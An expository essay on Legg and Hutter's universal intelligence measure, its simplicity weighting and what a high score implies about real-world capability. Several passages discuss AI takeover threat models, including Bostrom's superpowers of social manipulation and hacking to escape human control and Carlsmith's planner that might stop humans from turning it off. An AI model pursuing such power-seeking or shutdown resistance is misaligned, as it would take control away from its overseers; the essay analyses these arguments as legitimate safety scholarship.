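# Universal intelligence, the weight it gives to simple environments, and real-world capability

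## The measure and its place in arguments about AI takeover

Universal intelligence is a score for how well an agent achieves goals across every environment that a computer could simulate, with simpler environments counting for more. The computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2007) proposed it in *Universal Intelligence* as a definition of intelligence that would fit machines, animals and people. They summarized what psychologists' definitions of human intelligence had in common in one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." The score, written Υ (the Greek capital upsilon), is their mathematical version of that sentence.

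Much the same idea of intelligence appears in arguments that a sufficiently intelligent machine could take power from humanity. But a machine with a high Υ would not obviously have the particular abilities needed for a takeover.

### Agents, environments and rewards

Legg and Hutter take their setting from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards. An agent is anything that receives observations and rewards and chooses actions in response. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward, given everything that has happened so far. The agent and the environment take turns without end. Legg and Hutter use rewards because their definition is meant for any machine, so they cannot assume that the machine understands instructions, and experimenters use food with rats for the same reason.

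Legg and Hutter use the Two Coins Game as an illustration. Someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle the player guesses how many heads will show. A correct guess wins both coins, a wrong guess wins nothing, and the game repeats with new coins. The player is the agent, the guess is the action, and the way the coins land is the observation. The environment is whatever tosses the coins and pays out, and the reward is a dollar or nothing.

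With fair coins, one head comes up half the time and each of the other results a quarter of the time, so the best policy is to always guess "one". If each coin is biased to land heads more than two-thirds of the time, two heads is the most likely result, and an agent that keeps count will eventually notice and switch to guessing "two". A person, a learning program and an enormous table of prepared answers all count as agents, as long as they turn a history of play into a next guess.

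The task is part of the environment. Rewarding wrong guesses would create a different environment, even if the coins fell exactly as before.

### Building the score

An agent's score in one environment is the sum of its rewards, so which of two agents scores higher can depend on how many rounds are counted. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round, while another explores for eighty rounds, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1.0 in every round. After a hundred rounds the totals are about 90 and 36, but after a thousand the explorer is ahead. The usual remedy is to discount later rewards at a fixed rate. That rate then determines how far ahead an agent has to look, and Legg and Hutter did not want an adjustable parameter in a definition of intelligence. Instead, they admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. The value of agent π in environment μ, written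 V(π, μ), is then the total reward the agent can expect there, between 0 and 1.

The Two Coins Game as first described fails this condition, since it can pay a dollar a round for ever. One way to repair it is to pay 1/2 for a correct guess in the first round, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on. With fair coins, an agent that always guesses "one" then has a value of 1/2, and an agent that always guesses "zero" has a value of 1/4. But the first ten rounds now carry more than 99.9 per cent of the available reward, so an agent that needs fifty rounds to detect a bias gains practically nothing by detecting it. How much an agent gains from patience therefore depends on each environment's payment schedule.

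The score covers every environment of this kind whose probabilities a computer could calculate. These include environments that involve chance, such as the toss of a fair coin, because a program can calculate that heads has a probability of one half even though it can't predict the result. Because the score covers infinitely many environments, it can't weight them all equally, so some have to count for more than others.

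Legg and Hutter choose the weights by Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests already reward following this principle. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the four numbers and gives 58 as the next, but 58 would be marked wrong.

Applying the razor to environments requires a measure of simplicity, and Kolmogorov complexity, or K, provides one. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces an object. A string of a trillion zeros has a small K because a program of a few dozen characters can print it with a loop. If the string instead records a trillion tosses of a fair coin, almost certainly no program much shorter than the string can print it, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. There are 2ⁿ strings of n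 bits and fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits.

The K of an environment is likewise the length of the shortest program that specifies its rule. This length depends on the computer that runs the program, so the definition needs a reference machine, a universal computer chosen for measuring program lengths. Switching to another reference machine raises any K by at most the length of one translating program, which is the same for every object. Legg and Hutter therefore treat K as nearly independent of the choice of machine, though they concede that changing the machine can alter which of two agents scores higher.

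Each environment then receives a simplicity weight of $2^{-K(\mu)}$. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about a millionth. Each additional bit halves the weight because a bit has two possible values. The weight depends on the length of an environment's description, which may not match how hard it is to do well there. Legg and Hutter imagine a complex environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Its K is high, but an agent that does nothing would still get a perfect score.

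Multiplying value by weight in each environment, and adding up over the set E of all admissible environments, gives universal intelligence:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V(\pi, \mu)$$

Legg and Hutter apply the formula to a few agents. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that played world-class chess, has a very low Υ because it does superbly in one fairly complex environment and can do nothing in the rest. A crude program that records in a table which actions have earned rewards after which observations scores higher, because almost any environment has some regularity that such a table will capture. Legg and Hutter consider Deep Blue's low score the right result for a narrow machine. The comparison also suggests the main objection to the measure, that success in very simple environments can account for most of a score. No program can compute K in general, so nobody can calculate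 an exact Υ for a real system, and practical tests can only approximate it.

Legg and Hutter derived the measure from AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter had described some years earlier. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its history, uses each one's simplicity weight as its starting probability, works through all the possible futures, and takes the action with the greatest expected reward. No computer could run it. On its own reference machine, AIXI has the highest Υ that any agent can have, but Υ is a weighted total, so another agent can still do better in a particular environment. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a questioner offers you twenty banknotes one at a time, and you get each note if you say "yes". Any sensible agent is saying "yes" by the thirteenth note, but the questioner shoots whoever says "yes" to that one, so a dim player who had missed the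 pattern might say "no" and live.

### Two senses of "intelligence"

Such an exact definition of intelligence is especially useful to philosophers of AI risk, because some of them suspect that the usual argument uses the word ambiguously. *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) reconstructs that argument from two premises. The first, the singularity claim, is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a highly intelligent machine might have making paperclips as its only final goal. The conclusion is that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity.

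Müller and Cannon accept both premises, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. They take the singularity claim to be about general intelligence, the kind humans have but more of it. The orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, the skill of finding means to an end that someone else has set. They model this instrumental sense on Legg and Hutter's one-sentence definition and AIXI. If the meaning shifts in this way, the premises cannot be combined and the argument is invalid.

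They then test both senses of intelligence, general and instrumental, in the singularity claim and the orthogonality thesis. General intelligence raises a problem for orthogonality. People reflect on their goals and sometimes change them, for reasons including ethical ones, and a machine that surpasses people across the board ought to be able to do the same. Instrumental intelligence raises a problem for the singularity claim. DeepMind's AlphaZero plays chess better than any human but endangers no one, because it has no information about the world beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to reason about things outside the game, such as its electricity supply.

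Müller and Cannon illustrate the point with an imaginary "AlphaGo+++", a massively improved Go program. Those who fear such a machine suppose it could work out that it cannot win if someone turns it off, or that killing all humans would improve its chances, but not that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon consider this distinction arbitrary. The online essay *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* makes a related complaint, that Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) shifts between three conceptions of intelligence: the ability to do most human cognitive tasks, a single measurable quantity of cognitive power, and skill at prediction and planning.

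The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks that the instrumental sense will do for both premises. In Häggström (2021), *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the main step concerns what happens when a paperclip-maximising machine does reflect on its final goal. To judge whether another goal would be better it needs a standard, and the standard it has at that moment is the number of paperclips. By that standard a change of goal is nearly always a bad idea. (He allows exceptions, as when a stronger machine threatens to destroy every paperclip in sight unless the first one changes its goal.)

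Häggström distinguishes being able to consider a thought from being able to conclude that it is true. AlphaGo+++ can consider whether killing all humans would be bad, other things being equal, but it will reject the idea, as a clever person rejects the idea that the moon is made of green cheese, because "bad" for this machine means "fewer games won". His one serious reservation is that objective moral truths might exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent might be able to discover them, and that they might move any agent that did. His reply fails only if all three conditions hold. He doubts that they do, but gives the combination some probability, which lowers the risk without removing it.

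Häggström seems to have the better of the exchange about goals, but he moves too quickly from the definition of intelligence to what a machine could do in the world. He writes that enough instrumental intelligence is just what the machine needs to fill the world with paperclips, since such intelligence is by definition good at achieving goals. That follows if the definition is about achieving this goal in this world. But Υ is a weighted total of the reward an agent earns across all computable environments, and the physical world with a paperclip factory in it is only one of infinitely many.

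If "intelligence" means Υ throughout, the ambiguity disappears. Orthogonality also follows easily, because the environment determines what earns reward and AIXI, as Müller and Cannon themselves point out, cannot revise its reward function. Even the puzzle about frames becomes easier to resolve. An agent whose environment is a Go board cannot bribe its opponent, but one whose environment is a world in which a Go match takes place may be able to, and it has a lower value there if it misses a profitable bribe. The width of the frame is therefore a property of the environment, and the question is which environments an agent does well in.

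The difficulty now lies entirely in the takeover premise, which is that a sufficiently intelligent system could take power from humanity. If intelligence is measured by Υ, the premise becomes that an agent with a high enough weighted total could do so. That may be true, but the definition of Υ doesn't mention people, computers or money, so the argument needs a separate reason to think that a high Υ would enable an agent to take power.

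### What a takeover would require

Bostrom's book is specific about the skills involved. The chapter summary *Superintelligence 8*, written for an online reading group in 2014, lists six "cognitive superpowers" that would matter to an AI trying to take control of the world:

- intelligence amplification, to improve its own abilities;
- strategizing, to reach distant goals and overcome opposition;
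- social manipulation, to win support and to escape human control;
- hacking, to steal hardware, money and infrastructure, and again to escape;
- technology research, to create military force, surveillance or space transport;
- economic productivity, to earn money that it can spend on the takeover.

A machine need not start with all six superpowers, since one that is very good at AI research might build itself the social skills it lacks. But Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. Whether a machine has a superpower therefore depends on how capable everyone else is, whereas its Υ does not depend on how other agents perform, which Legg and Hutter consider a merit of the measure. The same program, with the same Υ, might have a hacking superpower in a world with poor computer security but not in a world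 full of equally good defensive programs.

The same summary quotes an objection from the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who doubts that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom's evidence is that a modest increase in brain size and complexity gave humans their dominance over other animals. Davis replies that a much larger increase earlier in the evolution leading to humans had no such effect. He suggests that a supercomputer may be to a person what an elephant is to a mouse. His objection applies to any measure of intelligence, including Υ.

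Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, assumes less than Bostrom does and uses the word "intelligence" more carefully. By a more intelligent system, he means one that is better at things like planning, learning, communicating and remembering. He explicitly excludes broader notions like "achieving objectives", which is roughly what Υ measures. His argument depends very little on the term and concerns systems that meet three conditions.

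A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, or business, military and political strategy. Agentic planning means making and carrying out plans, in pursuit of objectives, based on a model of the world. Strategic awareness means that this model is broad and accurate enough to represent the effects of gaining or keeping power over people and the physical environment. A strategically aware planner could predict about as well as a person what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop humans from turning it off.

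AlphaGo, the real program behind Müller and Cannon's imaginary one, meets one of the conditions without meeting another. It uses a model of the game to look ahead through possible moves, and Carlsmith counts it as an agentic planner. But it has no strategic awareness, because it models only the game. A language model might have strategic awareness without agentic planning, if it had a rich picture of the world but did not use it to choose its own actions.

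Carlsmith describes his conditions as closer to necessary than to sufficient for danger, and they enter only the first of his six premises. The later premises concern whether people would build and deploy such systems, whether the systems would seek power in unintended ways, and whether anyone could stop them. An agent could therefore meet all three conditions and never take over. But an agent that falls well short of them is not the kind of system his argument is about, so his list is a fair minimum standard for judging an agent with a high Υ.

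### Entailed, usual or merely possible

If someone could show that a machine had a very high Υ, what could they conclude about its ability to persuade, plan, or get resources?

The strongest answer would be that the score entails the ability, so that no possible agent could score so high without it. Legg and Hutter lean toward this view when they write that an agent with a high Υ must, by definition, work well over a wide range of environments. But an agent can work well over a wide range of environments and still fail in some of them. Describing one agent, however artificial, that has the score but lacks a particular ability is enough to refute the entailment for that ability.

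A high score on the measure could still be useful for predicting a real-world capability, even if it doesn't logically imply it. Perhaps the high-scoring agents that people actually build will nearly always have the capability too, much as people with high IQ scores tend to do well at school. A purely theoretical counterexample would not refute this kind of connection. But an argument that relies on the connection needs a bridge premise linking a high score to a particular real-world capability, and evidence for that premise, from tests or from an understanding of how such agents come to score well.

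It could also turn out that a high Υ neither rules out the ability nor makes it more likely. A machine with a high score might be very good at persuasion or hopeless at it, and the score would not help us predict which. An argument for takeover would then need evidence other than Υ for the capabilities it assumes.

These answers can differ between abilities. Looking a few steps ahead helps in many environments, including some very simple ones, while the ability to talk a guard into opening a door is useful only in environments that have guards, doors and a language.

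## How the simplicity weight divides the score

Every computable environment affects Υ, including those with guards, doors and a language. The simplicity weight determines how much influence each environment has, and therefore which abilities can noticeably change an agent's score.

### Why the weights cannot be equal

If every environment had the same positive weight, however small, an agent that earned half the available reward in each would have an infinite score, and so would an agent that earned a tenth, because there are infinitely many computable environments. If the common weight were zero, every agent would score zero. The weights therefore have to add up to a finite total. Under any such scheme, some finite set of environments carries 99 per cent of the weight, while infinitely many others share the remaining 1 per cent. Critics can dispute which environments Legg and Hutter favour,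 but any alternative would also put nearly all its weight on a finite set.

Equal weights are possible over a finite set, but they would make a bad measure. In a game of ten rounds, for example, an agent guesses the next digit of a hidden sequence of 0s and 1s. There are 1,024 such sequences. If they all count equally, every agent averages five correct guesses, because at each point half of the sequences that fit the digits so far continue with a 0 and half with a 1. An agent that notices alternation does well on 0101010101, but its wrong guesses on sequences that begin by alternating and then stop offset that gain.

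This is a small instance of the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which Edmonds took to show that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem assumes equal weights, which their measure does not use. Their reply is sound, but it also means that Υ can rank agents only because it gives some environments more weight than others.

### The case for Occam's razor

Legg and Hutter choose the favoured environments by considering the agent's position. An agent does not know which environment it is in. It has a record of past observations, and many different environments could have produced that record. The number sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 gives an idea of how many. The long formula that continues it with 58 is the same as

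$$2k + 2(k-1)(k-2)(k-3)(k-4),$$

which is the obvious rule, 2k, plus a term that vanishes for the first four numbers. Replace the 2 in front of that extra term with any other number, and the formula still fits 2, 4, 6, 8 but predicts a different fifth number. The evidence cannot decide between these rules. Someone who answers 10 prefers the rule without the extra term.

The same preference applies in the game with twenty banknotes. After twelve rounds, the player's record fits a plain game in which "yes" always wins the note. It also fits the actual game, in which "yes" is fatal in the thirteenth round, and a third game in which "no" is fatal in that round. The programs for the two deadly games are about equally long, and the safe answer in one is fatal in the other, so together they give no reason to change course. That leaves the plain game, whose program is shorter because it contains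 no exception. If the exception takes 20 bits to describe, the plain game has about a million times the weight of either deadly one. Legg and Hutter want a measure that rewards agents, on average, for using the razor correctly, even if doing so occasionally gets an agent killed. For the same reason, they weight environments by complexity and not by difficulty.

An environment's simplicity weight, which halves with each additional bit in its shortest program, is the probability that coin tosses would produce that program. If the reference machine is fed a run of coin tosses in place of a program, the chance that the tosses begin with a particular program of n bits is 2⁻ⁿ. Legg and Hutter use a type of machine on which no complete program is the beginning of another, so a run of tosses can begin with at most one program. The chances for all programs therefore add up to at most 1, and no agent's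 Υ can exceed 1.

Michel Halmes's master's thesis, *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013), describes how Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the mathematical theory of program length, turned this idea into an argument for Occam's razor. The shortest program that prints a string accounts for most of the probability that a random program prints it, up to a constant factor. The shortest description is therefore also the most likely, but only if we assume that a random program produced the data.

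### A score with three environments

A toy version of Υ with only three environments shows the effect of the weights. The shortest programs for these environments are 3, 5 and 40 bits long. Agent A succeeds completely in the first two environments and fails completely in the third, while Agent B does almost perfectly in the first two and perfectly in the third.

| Environment | Simplicity weight | Value for A | Value for B |
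|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bits | 0.125 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 5 bits | 0.03125 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 40 bits | about 0.0000000000009 | 0 | 1 |
| Total score | | 0.15625 | about 0.14844 |

A has the higher score, although most people would probably call B the more capable agent, since B does well in all three environments and A is useless in one. Complete success in the 40-bit environment adds less than 10⁻¹², a trillionth, to B's total, and A loses only that amount by failing there. B would still score lower than A if its value in the two simpler environments were 0.99999999999. A 40-bit program is short, taking up the same space as five characters of ordinary text.

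The same arithmetic gives a general rule. An agent's value in any environment lies between 0 and 1, so if two agents π and π′ have the same value everywhere except in environment μ, their scores differ by

$$|\Upsilon(\pi)-\Upsilon(\pi')| = 2^{-K(\mu)}\,|V(\pi,\mu)-V(\pi',\mu)| \le 2^{-K(\mu)}.$$

A single environment can therefore change Υ by at most its own simplicity weight. Suppose, for illustration, that it takes 2,000 bits to specify the rules of chess and a reward for winning. Going from hopeless to perfect play in that environment would then raise Υ by at most 2⁻²⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁶⁰².

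The rule needs some care, because an agent usually cannot change its behaviour in one environment alone. It responds to a history, and other environments can produce the same history. Alexander, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence*, address this by proving that, under mild conditions, a score like Υ equals, up to a constant factor, an agent's performance in one mixed environment. It behaves as though someone had drawn one of the ordinary environments at random before the start, with chances in proportion to the weights, without telling the agent which. In the toy case, the draw would produce the 3-bit environment 80 per cent of the time, the 5-bit one 20 per cent of the time, and the 40-bit one about once in 170 billion plays. If an agent changes how it behaves in some situation, its score can change by at most the total weighted chance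 of reaching that situation.

### Do environments under 100 bits decide the score?

Alexander, that theorem's first author, had already objected to how Υ divides its weight. His 2019 paper, *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, instead compares agents by a kind of vote among environments, partly because he considers Υ biased toward agents that perform well in simple environments. He points out that almost all environments have a K above 100, yet an agent's performance in those with a K of 100 or less almost completely determines its score.

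Legg and Hutter suggest approximating Υ in practice by running through the programs for environments from short to long, because the short ones contribute by far the most to the sum. Halmes criticises the measure for putting a very high weight on the simplest problems.

It would be a serious defect if a handful of environments did decide the score. Alexander proves that no single deterministic environment can measure intelligence. For any agent, a second agent that ignores its observations and recites the list of actions the first agent performed there will earn exactly the same reward. In the toy case, such a reciter could collect 80 per cent of the available score if the 3-bit environment were deterministic.

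Alexander states his claim about the 100 bits in one sentence, without proof. The first half is certainly true. There are fewer than 2¹⁰¹ programs of 100 bits or fewer, and infinitely many environments, so almost all environments need programs longer than 100 bits. But this half adds little, because it would be just as true of a million bits or any other limit.

A single complex environment has a negligible weight, but there are a great many of them, and their weights add up. In the toy case, B's success at 40 bits added almost nothing to its score because there was only one such environment. The agents' scores differed by about 0.0078, and B would close that gap if it succeeded and A failed in 8.6 billion environments of 40 bits. That many is conceivable, since there are about 1.1 trillion strings of 40 bits.

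How much they add up to depends on how fast the number of environments grows with the length of their programs. If it doubled with every extra bit, the growth would exactly offset the halving of the weight. Each length would have the same combined weight, and the total would be infinite. It grows a little more slowly because no program may be the beginning of another, so every program has to contain, in some form, the information about where it ends. For a program of n bits, that takes about K(n) bits, the complexity of the number n itself. The other n − K(n) bits are free. This allows about 2ⁿ⁻ᴷ⁽ⁿ⁾ different environments, each with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so their combined weight is

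$$2^{\,n-K(n)} \times 2^{-n} = 2^{-K(n)}.$$

The result holds up to a constant factor that depends on the reference machine. Strictly, it applies to environments whose complexity is within a fixed number of bits of n. The combined weight also cannot be much larger than 2⁻ᴷ⁽ⁿ⁾. The combined weights for all n must have a finite total, and a standard result shows that if a sequence has a finite total and a computer can approximate it from below, it exceeds 2⁻ᴷ⁽ⁿ⁾ by at most a constant factor.

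Because K(n) is much smaller than n, all the environments of n bits together weigh far more than any one of them. One environment of a million bits has a weight of about 10⁻³⁰¹⁰³⁰. But the Elias delta code, a common code for whole numbers, can write the number one million in 28 bits. All the environments of about a million bits together therefore weigh roughly 2⁻²⁸, or one part in 270 million, up to the constant factor, which is about the weight of a single environment of 28 bits.

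Suppose that every program on an imaginary machine consists of a length, written in the Elias code, followed by that many bits of data, and that each program describes a different environment. Environments with more than 100 bits of data then get about 14 per cent of the total weight, and those with more than a million bits get about 5 per cent. An actual reference machine would give other proportions, but the example shows that halving the weight for each additional bit of program length doesn't guarantee that complex environments are negligible as a group.

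The figure of 100 bits also means little by itself. If every program on a reference machine had to start with the same 200-bit preamble, no environment would be under 100 bits. The machine would still rank agents exactly as it would without the preamble, because every weight would shrink by the same factor. Every machine has some number of bits below which 99 per cent of the weight lies, but the definition doesn't require that number to be 100, or to be small.

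### What most complex environments are like

Υ does not give substantial weight to rich, lifelike worlds, because a typical complex environment is a fairly short rule together with a long stretch of patternless data. On the imaginary machine, a program with a million bits of data uses 28 bits to state the length of that data. The data itself can be any string, and almost all strings of that length have no pattern.

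In some of these environments the data is mere decoration. An agent might play the Two Coins Game in front of a screen that shows a million random dots, none of which affects the reward. Its value there depends on how well it guesses coins, so this complex environment mostly repeats the verdict of the simple one. (It does also penalise an agent that the dots distract.)

In other environments, which actions earn reward depends on the data. Suppose the agent plays a longer version of the ten-round guessing game, guessing a secret sequence of 100 digits one at a time, and each correct guess earns half as much as the one before. Averaged over all possible sequences, every agent collects half the reward. These environments can therefore have a large combined weight and still contribute almost nothing to the differences between agents' scores.

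Long data can affect the score, though, when the agent has a chance to learn it. Suppose an environment displays a million random digits and later rewards the agent for recalling them. An agent with a large memory will beat a forgetful one in practically every environment of this kind, so the ability to remember gets the combined weight of the whole group. The same is true of environments that contain a huge random maze and reward the agent for finding its way around. Υ therefore gives some credit for learning and using a large body of arbitrary facts, which is more than the objection implies.

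Competence that depends on a particular complicated structure, such as chess, barely affects the score. Infinitely many environments involve chess, with different opponents, prizes and decorations, but together they weigh less than the million-bit environments do. Suppose a fixed procedure can extract the rules of chess from the programs of a set of environments. Producing one of those programs by coin tosses and then running the procedure is a random way of producing the rules. No random way of producing an object can be more than a constant factor likelier than tossing its shortest program directly. If the shortest program for the rules is 2,000 bits long, the combined weight of all the environments in the set is therefore only about 2⁻²⁰⁰⁰, times a constant that depends on the procedure and the machine.

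Alexander's objection therefore still holds in a different form. If an ability is useful only where a particular structure of n bits is present, it can add no more than about 2⁻ⁿ to Υ, however many environments reward it. An agent that learns chess quickly because it learns everything quickly may well have a high Υ, but its ability at chess adds almost nothing to Υ.

### Are simpler environments more likely?

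The economists Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski dispute the reason for adopting the simplicity weight. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025, revised May 2026), they welcome the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions across a wide range of environments. They recognise Υ as an instance of Bayesian decision theory, which assigns a subjective probability to each way the world might be and uses those probabilities to average the results, but they object to the probabilities Υ uses.

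Dominitz and Manski find the word "simplicity" vague, and expect people, and perhaps superintelligent machines, to disagree about what it means. They know of no "serious foundation" for believing that simpler environments or hypotheses are more likely to be true. They see simplicity and complexity side by side in the sciences, as when elementary particles combine into planets and galaxies, or binary chips into the internet. They also see no reason to select one hypothesis when a scientist could report what follows from each plausible hypothesis that fits the evidence.

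Some of these objections apply to Occam's razor as a slogan but not to Legg and Hutter's version. K has an exact meaning once someone has chosen a reference machine. AIXI weighs all the hypotheses that fit its history instead of selecting one. A short program could still describe a universe in which particles combine into galaxies, if a few rules govern how the particles behave.

The central complaint is harder to dismiss. Legg and Hutter do call the simplicity weight an a priori probability, chosen to make complex environments less likely, and the coin-toss argument depends on the unproven assumption that a random program produced the world.

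The best reply gives up the claim that the world is probably simple. Suppose someone, or something, selected the actual environment using quite different probabilities, w(μ), which a computer could calculate. Whatever they are, the simplicity weights satisfy

$$2^{-K(\mu)} \ge c \cdot 2^{-K(w)}\, w(\mu)$$

for every environment μ, where K(w) is the complexity of w, and c is a constant that depends on the reference machine. A predictor that starts from the simplicity weights is therefore never far behind one that knew w from the beginning. Its handicap is about K(w) bits, which a limited amount of evidence makes up.

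Suppose that all environments of about a million bits are equally likely and no others are possible. This assumption is very unfavourable to simplicity, yet the handicap is only a few dozen bits, for the same reason that those environments had a combined weight of about 2⁻²⁸. Starting from the simplicity weights is therefore more a precaution than a bet that the world is simple. Dominitz and Manski quote a similar defence by Sterkenburg, which recommends Occam's razor in machine learning as a means to good predictions, without assuming that the truth is simple. They accept that simplicity can matter in choosing an algorithm, but find its wider relevance to decisions unclear.

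Dominitz and Manski describe two decision rules that need no probabilities. The maximin rule ranks choices by their worst possible result. It gives every agent the same score when applied across all computable environments, because some environments give no reward whatever the agent does. The minimax-regret rule ranks choices by the most they could fall short of the best available choice.

This rule has the same problem. Consider environments that give a reward of 1 if the agent enters an n-bit password correctly at the first attempt, and 0 otherwise. For any agent, there is some password that it enters with a probability of at most 2⁻ⁿ, so it falls short of the best agent for that password by at least 1 − 2⁻ⁿ. As the passwords get longer, this shortfall approaches 1 for every agent, including AIXI and an agent that acts at random. Neither rule can rank agents unless some environments are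 excluded first. Dominitz and Manski recommend excluding some, and they regard intelligence, broadly, as the ability to specify a realistic set of possibilities.

The reply to them has a gap. The guarantee applies to a learner, which can correct its starting weights as evidence comes in, but the same weights stay fixed when Υ is used to grade agents. If the actual world were the 40-bit environment of the toy case, a learner that started from the simplicity weights could soon discover this. Agent B would earn all the reward in that world and agent A none, yet A would still have the higher score. The reply is therefore a good defence of AIXI's starting beliefs but a weak one of Υ as a forecast of success. Treating a high Υ as evidence that an agent would succeed in the actual world requires either the foundation that Dominitz and Manski could not find or separate evidence that the agent's success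 carries over from the environments that dominate its score.

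## How complex the real world is by this standard

The objection that Υ favours simple environments assumes that simple environments are easy and that the real world is not simple. The first assumption is largely wrong. The second holds up much better, though how much more complex the real world is depends on what a description of "the real world" has to include.

### Simple environments can be very hard

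Legg and Hutter warn that a complex environment is not necessarily a difficult one, even though some psychologists define intelligence as the ability to deal with complexity. They call a problem difficult if its simplest good solution is complex. Their example environment, which gives the full reward whatever the agent does, is therefore easy, however long its program is.

Their definition works less well for simple environments. The rules of Go fit on a page, and people have studied the game for more than two thousand years without mastering it. Yet Go has a perfect solution that is hardly longer than its rules. A program could play out every possible continuation to the end of the game and choose the move that leads to the best result it can force. No computer could finish the search, since Go has about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, but the program itself is short. The same trick works in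 any environment μ that ends after a stated number of rounds. Some practically perfect policy π* always satisfies

$$K(\pi^*) \le K(\mu) + c,$$

where c is roughly the length of the search routine. By Legg and Hutter's definition, then, a simple environment of this kind can never be very difficult. What makes Go hard is the time that the short solution takes, and K takes no account of time.

Other hard tasks can be stated just as briefly. An environment can show the agent a mathematical conjecture and reward a valid proof. Its program needs only some axioms, a supply of conjectures and a routine that checks proofs. Here too a short solution exists in principle, because one program can list every theorem that follows from a set of axioms, in order of the length of its shortest proof, as the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber notes in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*. Another environment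 could display the output of a hash function, which turns any message into a short jumbled code, and reward a message that produces that code. A computer can calculate the code for a message in a fraction of a second, but for a good hash function nobody knows a way to find a message that produces a given code that is much better than guessing.

The cellular automaton Rule 110 is a more extreme example. Each cell in a row is 0 or 1, and its next state depends only on itself and its two neighbours. Eight bits are enough to write down the rule, one for each pattern that three cells can form. Given a suitable starting row, Rule 110 can carry out any computation a computer can. An environment could run it for a trillion steps and reward the agent for predicting the state of a single cell.

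Rules that fit within Alexander's limit of 100 bits can still produce surprising behavior. A Turing machine is a minimal computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, and the rule table for one with five internal states and two symbols fits into 46 bits. One of these machines runs for 47,176,870 steps before it stops. Mathematicians did not prove until 2024 that no other machine of this size runs longer and then stops.

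Simple environments can be hard, so Υ does not mostly reward success at easy tasks. But very hard environments barely distinguish between practical agents. If none of them can reverse the hash or predict the automaton, they all earn about the same there, and their scores differ mainly because of simple environments of moderate difficulty. An environment also gets no extra weight for being difficult, so skill that is useful only at Go still adds almost nothing to the score.

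### The length of the laws of physics

The real world may be an environment with a short program and a very long running time. Hutter (2009) tries to estimate the length of that program in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*. He starts with the standard model, which covers all known particles and all forces except gravity, and adds a theory of gravity. The equations take one line, and the twenty or so constants that physicists have to measure bring the total to about a page. A second page defines the symbols, and a third supplies the underlying mathematics, from sets to complex numbers.

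Hutter guesses that turning these three pages into a program that simulates the universe would take about ten pages, or 20,000 characters, which is 160,000 bits. He conjectures that the shortest program is much shorter, maybe a tenth of that, or 16,000 bits. Chemistry and everything else would follow from running it. He calls these numbers a quick rule of thumb and admits that the combined equations are probably inconsistent as they stand. String theory, which aims to unify the two theories, would not shorten the program much. Its equations are more elegant, but the program would also have to specify which of the theory's many solutions is our universe.

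Sixteen thousand bits is very little for a universe, about one page of text, but Υ gives an environment of that complexity a simplicity weight of only about 10⁻⁴⁸¹⁶. A reference machine with the standard model built in would give our universe a far greater weight, though choosing that machine would mean deciding in advance that our universe is simple. Legg and Hutter would prefer to limit the complexity of the reference machine itself.

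The estimate also assumes that a computer could simulate physics. If none could, Υ would not include our world. Legg and Hutter reply that no known law of physics is uncomputable, and that even if physics were uncomputable, a computable approximation would be extremely accurate over a huge range of situations. In *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, Nate Soares (2015) agrees that the standard model seems computable to any finite precision. But he points out that the world once looked Newtonian to scientists, and argues that a definition of ideal learning should not depend on today's physics being right.

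### Finding one agent in the universe

A program for the universe must also specify where the agent is before it counts as an environment. Hutter illustrates this with a very short program that writes the counting numbers in binary, one after another (1, 10, 11, 100, 101 and so on). The resulting string contains every finite pattern of 0s and 1s. If our universe is finite and a string of bits can represent it, then this string contains a complete high-resolution film of it. But the string is useless as a theory of physics, because nobody could predict anything with it without knowing where in the string our universe begins. Specifying that position takes about as many bits as describing the universe directly.

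Hutter concludes that a complete description of the world must include the observer. He lists the initial conditions, the laws by which the state changes, the observer's location, the random events, and what the observer can perceive.

Specifying the agent's location adds 111 bits. Hutter estimates that about 3 × 10²² stars have ever existed. If the simulation numbers them by date of birth, picking out the Sun takes 75 bits. Choosing the Earth from eight planets takes 3 more, and choosing one person from seven billion takes another 33. Hutter considers this a small addition given the predictive power of modern cosmology. Under Υ, however, an additional 111 bits divides an environment's weight by about 2.6 × 10³³. The location alone takes more than Alexander's 100 bits.

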